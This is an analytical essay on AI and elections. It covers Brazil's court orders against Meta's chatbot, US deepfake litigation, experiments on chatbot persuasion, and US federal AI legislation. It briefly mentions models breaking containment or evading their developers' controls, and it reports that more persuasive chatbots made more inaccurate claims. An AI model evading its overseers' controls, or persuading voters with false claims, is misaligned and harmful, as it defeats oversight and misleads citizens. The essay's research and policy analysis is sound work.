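The rule's hardest test came before the runoff of 25 October 2026 between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta's chatbot refused to make illustrations for Lula's campaign but carried out identical requests for Bolsonaro's, according to Veja's *TSE ordena que Meta trate de forma igual campanhas* (2026). Meta said it had temporarily blocked images of all candidates, as well as recommendations, to comply with the electoral rules. Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE determina isonomia após IA da Meta barrar imagens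 de Lula* (2026) reports that Meta then extended the block to prompts that used only a candidate's first name and ballot number. This extension suggests that the filter was badly built rather than intended to help Bolsonaro. The resolution does not clearly require blocking every image of a candidate, so Meta may have caused the problem by blocking more than it had to.

On 15 October Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze found that the tool had failed but saw no evidence that Meta had done this on purpose. He ordered Meta to treat the two campaigns equally, including in search results and recommendations, or pay R$500,000 a day. Five days later the court was still demanding proof of compliance, and the daily fine could rise to R$1 million, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *TSE aperta cerco sobre atuação da Meta na reta final da eleição* (2026). On 23 October, two days before the vote, another judge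 gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain their rules on AI and political content. Lula's campaign had complained about both companies, according to Jovem Pan's *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta e X explicarem regras sobre IA* (2026). It said that Grok, X's chatbot, answered similar questions about the two candidates differently, and that Meta had removed a video critical of Bolsonaro for supposedly excessive use of AI.

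Bellizze's later opinion, in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, describes Meta's compliance with the court's 17 orders as partial and late, and supports a fine. It also explains that this kind of election case follows a fast procedure that does not allow expert examination or complex technical evidence. The court could therefore act within days but could not examine the inner workings of the systems it was judging. A procedure like this would probably miss a chatbot that subtly favoured one candidate across millions of private conversations.

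Under Brazil's more cautious rule on automated accounts, a court may order the removal of a fake or automated profile only if it repeatedly commits electoral crimes or posts claims that the electoral courts have already found to be false. The owner has a right to a defence. Platforms may delete fake and automated profiles themselves. California's bot law requires less, since a bot may campaign for a candidate if it is disclosed as a bot. Neither rule is much use if nobody can tell that an account is automated, and modern language models make automated accounts difficult to detect.

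### The companies' own bans

AI companies can forbid political uses that an American state could not, because the First Amendment restricts the government rather than private businesses. OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, bans political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference and attempts to discourage voting. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that target voters for a campaign. Under the narrower policy, a candidate's assistant can use Claude to tidy up a speech.

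A company can enforce these bans only if it notices violations. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a developer that had used its models to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, but the bot was public and had been in the press. A campaign worker who asks for forty versions of a letter about school funding is harder to notice, because a teacher or a charity might make a similar request. A campaign can also avoid the policies by running an open-weight model on its own computers. And a company that tries to keep its products out of politics can still treat candidates unequally, as Meta did in Brazil.

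### Why California's ban failed

More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes. The most important ruling on them concerns a parody campaign advertisement with an AI-generated voice of Vice President Kamala Harris, which Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", posted in July 2024. California Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the video and on 17 September signed two bills against election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his own lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

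One of the laws, AB 2839, targeted people who spread deepfakes. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it banned knowingly and with malice distributing certain kinds of "materially deceptive" content for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days after it. These included realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election, and fakes about voting machines or election officials likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such content could sue.

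Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. AB 2839 applied only to speech about elections. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not flattering ones, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. It also let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves but barred ordinary people from posting labelled fakes of candidates, unless they were satire or parody.

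California argued that AB 2839 resembled laws against fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment permits. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a military medal, that a false statement does not lose its protection just because it is false. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or was injured by it, and only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm and let nearly anyone sue.

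Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest, citing the January 2024 robocalls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But the law failed because the state had not shown that less restrictive methods would be inadequate. The state could have limited the ban to falsehoods about when, where or how to vote, or to speech that actually intimidated voters or interfered with voting, or it could have let only the injured candidate sue. It could also have relied on existing laws, public education and fact-checking.

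Mendez also rejected the required label for satire. In many cases it would have filled the whole screen, and he wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He found the law too vague as well, because people could not know in advance what might harm a candidate's "electoral prospects".

Mendez's confidence in fact-checking is the weakest part of his opinion. California's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them, and a defamation case takes far longer than a campaign. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that Grok and Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, were already working at scale. A year later, Lula's campaign was complaining to a court about Grok's treatment of candidates. Better evidence on this point might help another state, but it would not justify a law that punishes only one side of an argument.

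### Platforms and Section 230

California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive deepfakes of candidates close to an election and to label certain other content as inauthentic. Mendez ruled against it on 5 August 2025. The challengers included Elon Musk's company X, which had its own suit against the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

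Mendez ruled that federal law preempted, or displaced, AB 2655, and so did not need to decide whether it violated free speech. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops states from holding a platform liable as the publisher of what its users post. AB 2655 would have done this by penalizing platforms that failed to remove users' videos. Mendez reasoned that the platforms themselves had no connection with the videos California disliked, according to Colorado Politics' *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* (2025).

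Section 230 does not protect the person who made the video. It may not protect a company's own chatbot either, because the chatbot's answers were not posted by another user. Courts have not settled this. Section 230 might therefore not stop a state from copying Brazil's ban on voting advice, but the state would still have to defend a rule that restricts speech because it is about an election.

California appealed in September 2025. The plaintiffs answered its brief in March 2026, and AB 2655 was still before the Ninth Circuit in July, according to National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. On 29 October it applied strict scrutiny to a different state law, on employers' compulsory political meetings, because that law singled out both a subject and a type of speaker, as National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s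 Captive Audience Ban on Ice* (2026) explains. AB 2839 also singled out both, so the ruling gives California little encouragement.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's deepfake law in January 2026, just before its restrictions were due to begin for that year's elections. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* quotes her finding that the state had not used the least restrictive means or shown that existing laws were inadequate. She also objected that the law's disclaimer would change the message of satire, and that the law exempted broadcasters and some other companies.

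### Why Minnesota's law survives

Minnesota's ban remains in force because the people who challenged it have failed on preliminary questions, even though it is a criminal law, which might seem to make it more vulnerable than California's.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued in September 2024 and asked for an order blocking the law while the case continued. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused. Franson had waited more than a year after the law took effect, which made it hard to argue that she needed the order urgently, and Kohls' labelled parodies did not appear realistic enough for the law to cover. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the refusal, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The court decided only that Provinzino had not abused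 her discretion.

In X's separate case, Provinzino paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls' case, but let the Section 230 claim proceed (internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025)). In December 2025 she refused to rule early in X's favor on that claim because X lacked standing, the right to sue that comes from facing a real injury. Minnesota punishes people who spread deepfakes with a particular intent, and X had not shown that it ever spreads them with that intent or that the state was likely to prosecute it (Bloomberg Law's *X's Preemption Claim on Minnesota Political Deepfakes Law Fails*).

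As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. The law is narrower than AB 2839 because it requires intent and exempts deepfakes made with consent. But it restricts speech based on its political subject, so a court that followed Mendez would apply strict scrutiny. Anyone prosecuted under the law would have standing to challenge it, which X lacked.

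### Narrower laws

Rules are safest from legal challenge when they do not depend on a message's political content. After the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers therefore generally need consent to use one in calls to mobile phones, whatever the message. Campaigns may still make up to three such calls to a landline in 30 days without consent. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court had already struck out the law's exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured one kind of message, but left the general ban in place.

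The ruling came too late to apply to the New Hampshire calls. The FCC instead fined the consultant behind them $6 million for disguising the number they came from, which was already illegal. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The ruling also does not cover AI-written text messages.

A ban on lies about voting procedures also has a good chance of being upheld. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A court can check a false polling date against an official calendar, which is much easier than deciding whether a parody has damaged a candidate. Such a law could have covered the Biden calls, which told people to save their vote for November, if it also banned false reasons for staying at home, but it would not cover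 a fabricated confession attributed to a candidate.

Arizona tries to cover that case without a ban. One of its laws requires a disclosure on deceptive deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days before an election, exempts satire, and fines violators $10 a day at first and $25 a day after fifteen days. Another gives candidates two years to sue over an impersonation. *Don't California My Arizona* presents these laws as a constitutional model, and they do avoid giving every viewer a right to sue. But no court seems to have tested them, and Mendez's reasoning on compulsory labels could be used against the disclosure law. The fines are also so small that a well-funded group could treat them as a cost of advertising.

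Labels on campaigns' own advertisements are easier to defend. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), and Mendez distinguished satirists from election advertisers. California's AB 2355 requires this kind of label, and the rulings against the state's other two laws did not affect it. However, it applies only to political committees. During the 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles, individual supporters of the candidate Spencer Pratt made AI videos of him as Batman and a Jedi, which spread widely and did not have to carry the label. For the same reason, the law would not have applied to the Harris parody that Newsom wanted to stop.

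## How much does AI sway voters?

Election rules like these assume that AI can change how people vote. Experiments show that a chatbot can change someone's opinion within minutes. It is much less clear how often this happens in real campaigns, and no study appears to have measured how many votes deepfakes have changed.

### What the experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and later published in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 British adults online and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told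 to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Votes may be harder to change than opinions about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had participants talk with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model backing Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one backing Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), the effect on opposing voters was about ten points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew both candidates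 well. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they may have reacted differently than they would in a real campaign.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their 6,923 participants exchanged text messages with either a model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did.

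| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

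Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A change of 1.9 points could still decide a close election, but only if a large share of voters had such a conversation.

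### What makes a model persuasive

AI's main advantage seems to be how much information it can supply. In the contest with the debaters, AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters who had practised against it.

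Tailoring arguments to each voter, which people often worry AI will do, added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, and extra training for persuasion sometimes added more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which of 12 replies would persuade someone most. Using its choices raised a small open-weight model's effect from about six points to nine, at least matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a frontier developer's permission.

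More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the 2025 conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

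The false claims don't seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of facts may run short of true ones. In the 2026 experiments, though, false claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

Such errors may not affect all parties equally. In all three countries in Lin and colleagues' study, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Nature Asia. The researchers had told the models to remain truthful, so Vargiu and Nai suggest in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the cause may be an imbalance in the information the models learned.

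### Do people act on their new opinions?

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily lead them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In their second experiment, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies tested.

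The effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. This suggests a campaign might gain more by using chatbots to get its supporters to vote than to win over opponents. But signing an online petition takes a minute or two, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone voted.

### From a paid conversation to a vote

The researchers paid most of these participants to talk about politics, whereas a campaign first has to get voters' attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found this difficult. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

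Chen and colleagues found that chatbots using models from late 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. These estimates assume that a chatbot would work as well on voters as on paid participants, while a video would keep only 1% of its laboratory effect. The median expert they surveyed expected a video to keep 14%, which would reduce the cost of each vote gained through video to about $7.

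Voters also hear from the other side, and they have weeks to forget what a chatbot told them. The following example turns a laboratory effect into votes in a state with four million voters. It compares a campaign's own chatbot with a general chatbot that people already use, and assumes that both argue for the same candidate. The other assumptions are:

- Half the voters see an advertisement for the campaign's chatbot, and 0.88% of those who see it have a conversation, as in Chen and colleagues' test.
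- A fifth of all voters discuss the race with the general chatbot. In a survey reported in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026), one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race.
- For every 100 people who have a conversation, the candidate gains ten supporters. This treats a ten-point change of opinion, about the size found in Britain, as ten changed votes.
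- A month later, on election day, a third of those new supporters remain.
- Everyone who had a conversation votes, and the rival campaign does not respond.

| | Campaign's chatbot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People who have a conversation | 17,700 | 800,000 |
| New supporters immediately afterwards | 1,770 | 80,000 |
| New supporters on election day | 590 | 26,700 |
| Gain in the candidate's vote share | 0.015 percentage points | 0.67 percentage points |

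The campaign's chatbot would change the result only in an extremely close race. The general chatbot could overturn a lead of about 1.3 points if all the new supporters would otherwise have voted for the opponent.

Most of these assumptions are generous. The ten-point effect is more than twice either effect Lin and colleagues found in the United States, and a rival with its own chatbot might win back many of the same voters. A general chatbot would probably also argue less forcefully for one candidate than the models in the experiments did. If slightly slanted answers won over one person in 100 instead of ten in 100, the gain would fall to 0.07 points. That is still more than four times the gain from the campaign's much more persuasive chatbot, because so many more people would use the general one.

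### Deepfakes and AI advertisements in real elections

Many experts expected the 2024 American presidential election to be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). After the election, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They also concluded that people could have produced similar deceptive material cheaply without AI. They studied what people had made, so their findings could not show how voters reacted.

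The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The Standard reports that the equivalent figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000.

More than 90% of the 2026 spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist quoted by KPBS, thinks the advertisements may have failed because they were often absurd. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. His guess is reasonable, but the results do not prove it, because some of the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and campaigns often spend heavily on races they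 are in danger of losing. No federal agency appears to have published an assessment of AI's effect on the midterms by early December.

Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry deepfakes could also make voters doubt genuine recordings. Chatbots offer little help in spotting fakes. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

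In Brazil, the fact-checking agency Lupa searched seven platforms every day from 16 August to 26 October 2026 and found 2,563 political posts made or altered with AI, of which 1,145 were deepfakes. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Election Flooded With AI Fakes* (2026) reports that 57% of the AI posts lacked the required label. Lupa found 232 deepfakes on candidates' official accounts, although Brazil bans deepfakes in campaign propaganda. The rules are strictest in the hours around each vote. In those hours, the number of deepfakes rose from 37 in the first round to 118 in the runoff.

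These figures show widespread disregard for the rules, but the number of posts is weak evidence of how many people saw or believed them. View counts are slightly more informative. Another fact-checking organisation, Aos Fatos, found 50 TikTok videos of invented voters explaining their choice, with 7.4 million views in total, according to La Prensa's *Lo que dejaron las elecciones de Brasil*. But many viewers may have scrolled past or recognised the videos as fake. Bruno Sartori, a Brazilian deepfake specialist interviewed in Pacete's (2026) *Na eleição mais afetada por IA da história*, thought deepfakes had done less harm than people feared because most were jokes and memes.

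### Chatbots' voting advice

Chatbots' voting advice is easier to test than the effect of a deepfake, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions many times and compare its answers with the parties' positions. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots against established voting guides such as StemWijzer, which match a voter's answers with the parties' recorded positions.

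In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Several smaller parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter agreed with them on everything. The authority did not think the bias was deliberate and blamed the way chatbots work, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. A chatbot generates a plausible answer from patterns in text, so it may name the parties that people write about most instead of working out the best match.

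The effect on the election was probably small. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots seldom recommended, narrowly came first. In a Dutch survey described by AlgoSoc, 84% of people aged 55 and over said they were unlikely to ask AI for political advice. But reliance on chatbots may grow, and people who would never ask a chatbot how to vote may still read its summary of a candidate.

### Which restrictions does the evidence support?

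The evidence best supports testing the general chatbots people already use. The Dutch authority found a serious fault in their voting advice, and the example above suggests that even a slight bias could matter in a close race if enough voters relied on the answers. A law could require companies to test their chatbots against the parties' published positions before an election and to publish the results. Brazil's ban on recommending candidates is stricter, but Vanguardia's *Los videos falsos hechos con IA inundan las elecciones en Brasil* reports that independent observers found some platforms had broken it. Meta tried to comply and ended up treating the two candidates unequally.

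The accuracy of campaign chatbots is also a concern, since people don't seem to notice false claims. Labels are unlikely to solve this, because they probably won't make voters much harder to persuade. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. A label would still let voters know that they are talking to a machine, which they may reasonably want to know.

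The experiments offer less support for limits on targeting, such as the EU's consent rule for political advertising. Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive, so the case for these limits has to rest mainly on privacy. A chatbot that remembered months of conversations with a voter might be more persuasive, but the researchers tested only short exchanges.

Deepfakes of candidates are now common, but no one has yet measured their effect on votes. The case for banning fakes about when or how to vote, such as the false Biden calls in New Hampshire, is clearer because a person who believes one may lose the chance to vote, even if the election result stays the same. To measure the effect of other deepfakes, researchers would need platform records of who saw them, which they could compare with surveys of the same people.

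## Can these constraints become law?

Legislators passed many election rules before anyone had measured AI's effect on voters, so a lack of evidence does not always prevent a law. President Trump is the main obstacle to binding federal rules on frontier developers. He has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal restrictions on AI, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029.

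Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 senators to end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), written before all the results were final, the law firm Jones Walker expected the Democrats to fall short of all three totals.

Supporters could try to attach AI rules to a bill the government can hardly do without, such as the annual defence bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* mentions this route and suggests that the filibuster favours bills with sponsors from both parties. One such bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits.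 Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will expire if the current Congress does not pass it, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in January.

Most of the measures Democrats have announced for the new Congress are still plans or drafts. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person, and she plans a bill on independent testing. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. National Law Review notes that the party disagrees about licensing, liability and taxation,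 so even Democratic votes for the stricter bills are uncertain.

Congress can obtain some disclosure without a new law. Senior House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore that request now, but from January the same Democrats will chair committees that can subpoena documents and question executives under oath. The committees could use subpoenas to uncover failures that no reporting law covers, but not to make a company change how it trains a model.

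Trump opposes new statutes, but his officials have still intervened. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models for nearly three weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

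### Lawsuits to halt development

Four nonprofit groups have asked a court to bar AI companies from developing or deploying new models. The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems.

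The groups must show that the companies' conduct caused them a loss. They say it forced them to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court accepted that argument from a doctors' association in 2023. It will be harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry's research because of catastrophes that have not happened. The summer's break-ins are evidence of actual harm, but they more directly support an order to contain tests properly than an order to stop building models.

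Some states have asked for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No accepted method exists for proving that a model is aligned, so the eight states' order could amount to a ban on self-improvement. But it would apply only to OpenAI, which has said it wants rules for the entire industry.

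### Attempts to displace state laws

States have passed the only binding American laws written for frontier models. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could therefore remove rules as well as create them. The table lists the main attempts.

| Date | Attempt | State rules at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year ban in Trump's tax bill | Nearly all regulation of AI | The Senate removed it |
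| Late 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | State AI laws generally | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Laws the administration considers excessive | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Laws on how AI is built, for three years | Its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Some frontier safety rules, with exceptions | Pending |
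| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Anthropic is revising it |

Politicians from both parties opposed the early attempts at preemption. Common Dreams' *Does Swarm of Lobbyists at Governors Summit Help Explain Democrats' Silence* (2025) reports that seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders in June 2025 to defend state protections. House Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the defence bill, according to Kleinman's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. Trump's executive order followed, setting up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatening to withhold federal funds from those whose AI laws the administration disliked.

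In return for limiting state laws, the June draft would have required large developers to let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. The auditing duties and the broadest limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

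OpenAI proposed its own version that month, called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy recent state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A single national rule would save companies from having to comply with several similar ones, though frontier developers can easily manage that work. But a state that lost its power to legislate could not fix a definition that proved too narrow, and California might be unable to adopt its November proposals for a 48-hour deadline and wider reporting. National Law Review now considers preemption far less likely, because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

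### What Anthropic's draft would have done

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October, and the company confirmed that it was circulating the draft among lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

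The draft would also have overridden state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reports, including much of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the audits in Illinois SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. Instead, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have assessed each company. Companies could have paid the evaluators directly, and the evaluators would have had 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

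No other developer appears to have backed the draft publicly, and no member of Congress has introduced it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI at first called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. He thought the draft had better provisions on auditors' access to information but much weaker ones on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies rather than models, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes both and accuses Anthropic of trying to get preemption passed in the last months of a Republican Congress.

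Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied a few days after the leak that the draft was a translation of the company's June framework and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He wrote that preemption should be narrow and bring a national standard that is generally stronger than the state rules it replaces. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He argued that courts should guard against abuse of the blocking power because it is so substantial, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

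Cimino also pointed out that a court could have halted a model's internal use, and that companies would have had to report when a model broke containment and got into outside systems. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the $1 billion threshold would have left the Hugging Face attack unreported. His objection is a fair criticism of the blocking power, but if Cimino's description is right, the draft would have required a report that SB 53 did not. Stanciuc (2026) confirms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to change the text.

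### Does the lobbying contradict the essays?

In his November essay, Amodei asked for much stronger powers than those in the October draft, including a power to block models even when no disaster is imminent. He also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

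Bullock liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the company had used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", which did none of the sensible things the essay describes. In his view, the company's past lobbying is consistent with wanting to race to recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. According to Common Dreams, he does not believe the draft was an accident and predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice.

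Anthropic does not appear to have answered this charge. Cimino's October statement comes closest to a reply. He said the ideas in Amodei's first essay on pacing were too new to put into legislative language, which partly explains the difference. But Anthropic did not need new ideas to leave state laws alone. In June it had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and a law whose blocking power applied only when catastrophe was that imminent was not very strong.

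Bullock's claim about all of Anthropic's past lobbying goes too far. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before it passed, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that September. But SB 53 is a transparency law, and it required little change from Anthropic, which already published most of the required information. Anthropic's record therefore shows that it will support modest rules, but not whether it would support rules that could stop its own work. Bullock suggests a good way to test this, by turning the November essay into a bill and asking Anthropic to endorse it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

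### The case against new rules

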